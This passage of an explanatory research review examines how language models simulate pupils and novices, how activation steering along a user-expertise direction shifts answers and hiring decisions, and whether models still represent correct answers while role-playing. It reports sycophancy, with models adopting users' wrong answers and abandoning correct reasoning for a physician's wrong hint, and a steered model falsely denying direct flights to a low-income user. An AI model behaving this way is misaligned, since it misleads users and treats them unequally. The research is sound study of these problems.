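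The researchers examined 3,339 replies by simulated pupils in 130 conversations. The conversations covered Raphael's lesson, a first-grade addition lesson, and a fifth-grade science lesson about identifying a mystery substance. The table shows how many replies broke the pupil's profile and what percentage of those violations were leaks.

| Lesson | Violations | Knowledge leaks, % | Metacognition leaks, % |
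|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 181 | 36.5 | 7.7 |
| Subtraction | 251 | 66.9 | 12.4 |
| Mystery substance | 56 | 55.4 | 10.7 |

These figures don't measure how often simulated pupils leak, because Xu and colleagues chose only conversations that contained at least one violation. In the addition lesson, the two types of leak together made up at most 44 per cent of the violations. The rest included cases where pupils failed to do something they could do according to their profile.

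Xu and colleagues then took cases of leakage from the subtraction and science lessons and gave several models the question that had preceded each leak, with and without the earlier conversation. The table shows how often GPT-5.3, which had played the pupils in those lessons, broke the profile again.

| How the model received the question | Subtraction, % | Mystery substance, % |
|---|---|---|
| On its own | 61.7 | 21.6 |
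| With a transcript of the conversation in the system prompt | 90.0 | 47.1 |
| After a replay of the conversation, turn by turn | 88.3 | 37.3 |
| After a new conversation, with the model writing all the pupil's replies | 70.0 | 33.3 |

Some of this increase is due to the choice of cases. The researchers picked moments when GPT-5.3 had already failed in conversation, so recreating the conversation should often recreate the failure. But most of the other models showed a similar pattern, even though the researchers hadn't selected the cases based on those models' failures. Xu and colleagues suggest that, in a conversation, keeping the misconception conflicts with responding to the teacher, though they did not test this.

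More capable models generally leaked less, the opposite of what happened in the reading test. A possible reason is that more capable models are better at following the exact procedure in Raphael's profile, while the fifth-grader prompt contains no procedure. Comparing a vague prompt and a detailed profile on the same questions would test this explanation.

Extra reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.5 leaked slightly less with high reasoning effort than with no reasoning on single questions, but more in conversation. These differences could be due to chance, because the test may have been small. The percentages for GPT-5.3 are consistent with as few as 20 subtraction cases and 17 science cases, each run three times. The scoring is also somewhat uncertain, because four language models judged most of the replies, and human reviewers agreed with about 81 per cent of the majority verdicts they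 checked.

### Essays at a set standard

Sounding like a pupil is harder in an essay than in a short reply. In *SWIM*, Do, Kontak and Sachan (2026) gave models an essay task and target marks for qualities such as content, organisation, and spelling and grammar. The marks came from real essays by pupils in grades 7 to 10. An automatic marker then scored the models' essays, and the researchers measured how well its scores agreed with the targets, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

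Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.51 and GPT-5.4 only 0.19 when the prompt described strong and weak writing. Five examples of real essays raised these averages to 0.58 and 0.28. When asked for weak writing, the models tended to add superficial errors to otherwise competent prose. Small models that the researchers trained on pupils' essays matched the target marks much better, but their weak essays were still too polished.

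Do and colleagues conclude that models adjust content more easily than language. Claude's scores of 0.54 for content and 0.31 for spelling and grammar fit that conclusion. But essays based on a source text had a separate mark for language, and Claude scored 0.64 on it, as high as for keeping to the task. The type of essay may therefore matter as much as whether the mark is for content or language.

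### The toddler and the fifth-grader

In the Wharton study, a toddler persona lowered the exam scores of four out of six models, while in the Norwegian test the fifth-grader role can have reduced the models' performance only slightly. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the other two Wharton models scored about the same in the toddler role. In both studies, models often performed better than the children they were asked to imitate.

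Still, some models lost accuracy when playing a child and others didn't. The most useful evidence on why comes from Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* They gave 11 models 489 NAEP questions, with and without an instruction to answer as an average pupil in grade 4, 8 or 12. They then ranked each model against real pupils by percentile, where the 50th is average. The table shows how the role changed five models' percentiles on the grade 4 questions.

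| Model | Maths | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.6 → 18.5 | 98.2 → 5.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.0 → 44.7 | 99.7 → 61.8 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 99.8 → 75.3 | 99.9 → 24.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6 → 97.6 | 99.9 → 99.9 |
| o3-mini | 98.9 → 98.3 | 99.3 → 99.9 |

The same role lowered Qwen's reading performance to near the bottom of the class, while o3-mini's stayed near the top. An average over several models can therefore depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

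The age of the models doesn't explain the pattern. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B both date from 2024. The Norwegian test included models from 2024 and 2026, all of which scored above 95 per cent. Both that test and the Wharton study included GPT-4o mini.

Wording has the best experimental support as an explanation. Srivatsa and colleagues tried three versions of the role, and the most detailed one changed the scores most. It told the model to consider whether an average pupil would get the question right and, if not, to give the pupil's most likely wrong answer. The table above doesn't show which version it reports, so some of the large drops may result from directly asking for wrong answers. Balog and Bakken's below-average reader prompt also shows the effect of wording, since it greatly changed Gemini's score on the same questions. But Llama didn't follow that prompt, so a strongly worded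 role doesn't work on every model.

Question difficulty may also matter. The Norwegian pupils' questions have answers in the text, while a graduate physics question may take several steps of reasoning, which a babbling toddler persona could disrupt. None of these studies tested this directly, and models can lose accuracy on easy questions and keep much of it on hard ones. Qwen's score fell sharply on fourth-grade reading. When told to be weak students, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 25 points on school arithmetic, while Li and colleagues' models kept much of their ability on medical questions.

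The effect of naming a misconception is the least certain. The Wharton toddler believes that the moon is made of cheese, which doesn't imply any particular wrong answer to a chemistry question and may only signal that the character gets things wrong. Raphael's misconception determines his answer exactly, yet GPT-5.3 often gave the correct answer. Isolating the effect would require comparing prompts with and without the misconception while keeping the age, the model and the questions the same.

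## How a model represents the expertise of its user

Most of the studies so far changed a prompt and examined the answer. Fuentes and Mueller also looked for a representation of the user's expertise in the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, then altered those numbers to see whether the answer would change.

### From sentences to a direction

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer revises a token's list using the lists for earlier tokens. These numbers, called activations, change with the prompt, unlike the model's weights. Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the study, has 32 layers and computes 4,096 numbers for each token at every layer.

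A list of two numbers can mark a point on a map, and a list of 4,096 numbers can mark a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. If sentences from experts and novices tend to fall in different parts of that space, the line from the novice part to the expert part is a direction for expertise.

Fuentes and Mueller wrote expert sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and novice sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic", without naming any profession. They averaged the activations for each set at one layer and subtracted:

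e = (average for expert sentences) − (average for novice sentences)

To score a new prompt, they took the activation h of its last token and measured how far it lies along e:

E = (h · e) / |e|

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and |e| is the length of e. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the expert sentences averaged (5, 2) and the novice sentences (2, −2). Then e is (3, 4), with a length of 5. A prompt with activation (3, 1) would score (3 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2.6, between the novice average of −0.4 and the expert average of 4.6.

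A high score doesn't show that the model uses this information, and e will contain anything else that separates the two sets of sentences, such as confidence. Fuentes and Mueller therefore steered the models, which means adding a multiple of e to the activations during processing:

new h = h + α × e

With α = 2, the prompt at (3, 1) would move to (9, 9). A negative α moves the activations towards the novice end.

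### Steering the reading level

The three models were small and dated from 2024. Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have roughly 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3-8B has roughly 8 billion. GPT-5 wrote 100 questions for each of 20 common occupations, divided equally among people with 0, 2, 10 and 20 years of experience. With five answers to each question, every comparison between groups of users uses 10,000 answers per group.

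Steering towards expertise raised the reading level of the answers, measured as the average of their Flesch-Kincaid and Dale-Chall scores, and steering away lowered it. The size of the effect varied by occupation.

Fuentes and Mueller used strong steering, mostly setting α to 5 or −5, and to −10 for Gemma-2-9B. These values shift the model by five or ten times the gap between an average expert sentence and an average novice one. The results show that the direction can affect wording, but not how much it contributes when a user only mentions a job. They also stopped every answer at 100 tokens, or about 75 words, so the reading levels describe only the openings of longer answers.

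One of their examples suggests that steering also changed the content. A developer asked what to include in a first pull request (a proposed change to shared code). Without steering, Llama advised choosing a small, easily reviewed issue. When steered towards the novice end, it began by defining a pull request. When steered towards expertise, it skipped the definition and recommended writing a description that non-technical colleagues could follow. All three openings are reasonable. In another example, steering Gemma-2-9B towards expertise barely changed the wording of the opening.

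### Which users score as experts

In nearly every occupation, the score was higher when the user claimed a job relevant to the question than when the user claimed an unrelated one. The score was also higher for adults than for children in all three models, and higher for college graduates than for people who had never attended college in all but Gemma-2-2B. The reading level of the answers also differed by the user's age and education, although no user had asked for simpler or harder language.

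A user's race or gender could change the score while the reading level hardly changed. Gemma-2-2B's scores were higher for users who said they were White or Black than for Hispanic or Asian users. Gemma-2-9B's scores were high for Black and Hispanic users. Fuentes and Mueller call these differences latent biases, but they also report with their main results that they saw no significant differences for race or gender. The rankings also differ between the models, so they are weak evidence of any particular prejudice.

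Gemma-2-9B gave low-income users high expertise scores, but high-income users generally got more complex answers. Something besides this direction must also affect the reading level.

Other work supports the idea that a model can hold information about a person that barely shows in its answers. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) found directions for occupations assigned to the model itself, including two as similar as mergers lawyer and professor of corporate law. The directions were stable and distinct in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Adding them raised the share of answers fully in role by up to 22.8 percentage points for Qwen, but by at most 7.0 for Llama. As a control, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues also added random directions of the same size. The same control would be a useful check on the expertise direction.

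### A hiring decision

Fuentes and Mueller then asked the models whether to hire candidates for an IT job, based on 111 résumés with names that suggested different races and genders. The models could answer only yes or no, so they could not adjust their wording. The table shows the percentage of candidates hired.

| Model | Steered away from expertise | No steering | Steered towards expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
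| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8 | 49.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2 | 95.3 | 98.9 |

The direction therefore affects decisions as well as style. It may not be specific to expertise, though, because it largely overlaps with directions for qualities such as leadership and collaboration. Without steering, Llama's decisions didn't follow the score: the candidates it rejected scored slightly higher on average than those it accepted. Hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender.

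### Whether steering changes correctness

Fuentes and Mueller did not check whether any answer was true, so their results can't show whether steering affects correctness. Repeating the experiment on exam questions would test that.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) steered a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model along directions for the user's age, gender, education and income. When a user asked how to get to Hawaii, the model first suggested direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said that no direct flights were available. A user's budget has no bearing on which flights exist, so the steering changed a factual claim as well as the recommendation. This is a single anecdote about income, not expertise.

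Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025), in *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour*, did measure correctness, but they steered the model's own role. They built directions for 29 occupations and tested seven models, including both Gemmas, on 2,457 exam questions. Adding a direction generally raised accuracy in the matching subject. However, they chose the best layer and token position for each role using the same questions on which they reported accuracy. Their total of 213 million model runs implies about 200 combinations at each steering strength. The best of 200 arbitrary directions would probably beat the baseline even if none of them added expertise.

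There is also evidence that a user's claim of expertise has little effect on a model's answers. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models exam questions along with a wrong answer stated by the user. The models agreed with the wrong answer 63.7 per cent of the time on average, and whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert changed the rate by at most 4.4 per cent in any model. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for beginners, intermediates and experts largely overlapped. Wang and colleagues conclude that models don't encode a user's expertise.

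Similar activations in the last layer don't show that a model fails to represent its user's expertise. The last layer mostly determines the next token, which was often the same whoever was asking. Fuentes and Mueller used middle layers. Two sets of activations can also be very similar overall and still differ consistently along one direction.

The expertise of a third party can matter much more. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, followed medical exam questions with a hint that someone thought a particular wrong answer was right. Accuracy fell to 15 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 34 per cent for Gemma-2-9B when that person was a qualified physician, but fell only slightly when the person was a first-year medical student.

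Joswin and colleagues then tried to reproduce the effect by steering. For each question, they took the difference between the activations with and without the physician's hint. Adding a question's own difference switched 63 to 82 per cent of answers to the hinted option, but adding the average difference over all questions switched at most 7 per cent. The expertise direction is also such an average, which is a reason to doubt that it would change many exam answers. But the hinted letter varies from question to question, so averaging would cancel much of the hint's effect in any case.

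### The right answer behind a wrong one

Activations could also help settle whether a model playing a child still represents the right answer when it gives a wrong one. A researcher could collect exam questions that the model answers wrongly in that role, then test whether a probe can find the right answers from its activations. No published study appears to have done this for a child or a novice, though several have examined similar cases.

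In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) told three very small models to be a good, sharp, bad or dumb student, among other roles. The average probability of the right answer was only about a quarter of a percentage point lower with the negative roles than with the positive ones. For questions that a model answered correctly in one role but not in another, they copied activations from the successful run into the failed one. This made the right answer more likely, especially when they copied from the early layers, where the model processes the word "good" or "dumb". The method can show where the role takes effect, but not whether the failed run still contained the right answer, because the copied activations came from a run that produced it.

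In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used characters with outdated beliefs, such as Darwin in 1882. They trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones while the model had no role, then applied it to claims such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". Llama 3.3 70B always identified itself as the character when prompted to, but the probe scored the character's false beliefs close to other false statements on the same topics.

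Sturgeon and colleagues trained the model on 300 examples of a character's answers. This raised its probe score for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. When they made the trained model assert one of these beliefs and asked if it was sure, it stood by the claim 14 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for true statements from the same era. A more intensive method of character training raised the probe score by 0.12, and the model then stood by the false beliefs 62 per cent of the time.

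This is the best evidence that prompting a model to adopt a persona leaves its knowledge intact, but the probe is a rough measure. It scored the false beliefs at 0.43 after the lighter training, so they must have scored about 0.38 beforehand, well above a typical false statement. The probe seems to respond partly to how plausible a claim sounds. The statements were also in the user's message, so the probe measured how the model processed a claim it was given, rather than how it produced a wrong answer.

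A probe's reading can also reverse during role-play. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B the transcript of a conversation in which a chatbot praises the spiritual power of chakras. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78 per cent to zero, and a probe for factual answers classified the false answers as factual. On general science questions, accuracy was still 95 per cent and the probe's readings were roughly unchanged.

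That reversal doesn't show that the model had lost the facts. In a simpler test, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should reverse every answer. It then got 12 per cent of general yes-or-no questions right, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. A model can be wrong that consistently only if it has information about the right answers. Even so, the readings from a simple probe reversed. For the chakra test, the researchers had trained a probe whose readings held up under the opposite-day instruction, but they still reversed in the chakra conversation. When the model played both sides of an argument about machine consciousness, the readings switched back and forth with the role. The researchers take this as a sign of role-play rather than changed knowledge.

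The same doubt applies to Joswin and colleagues' claim that a physician's wrong hint erases the right answer. On questions where Gemma-2-9B followed the hint, their probe identified the right letter more than 90 per cent of the time in earlier layers but about 5 per cent of the time after a late layer. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the probe was picking up the hinted letter. They had trained it on prompts without hints, where the right letter was usually the one the model was about to give, so it may have learned to detect the model's choice rather than its knowledge of the right answer.

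In one example, Gemma reasoned in writing about a diabetic patient who had gone three days without insulin. It correctly concluded that the patient's urine would be low in bicarbonate, but then chose the physician's option, in which bicarbonate was raised.
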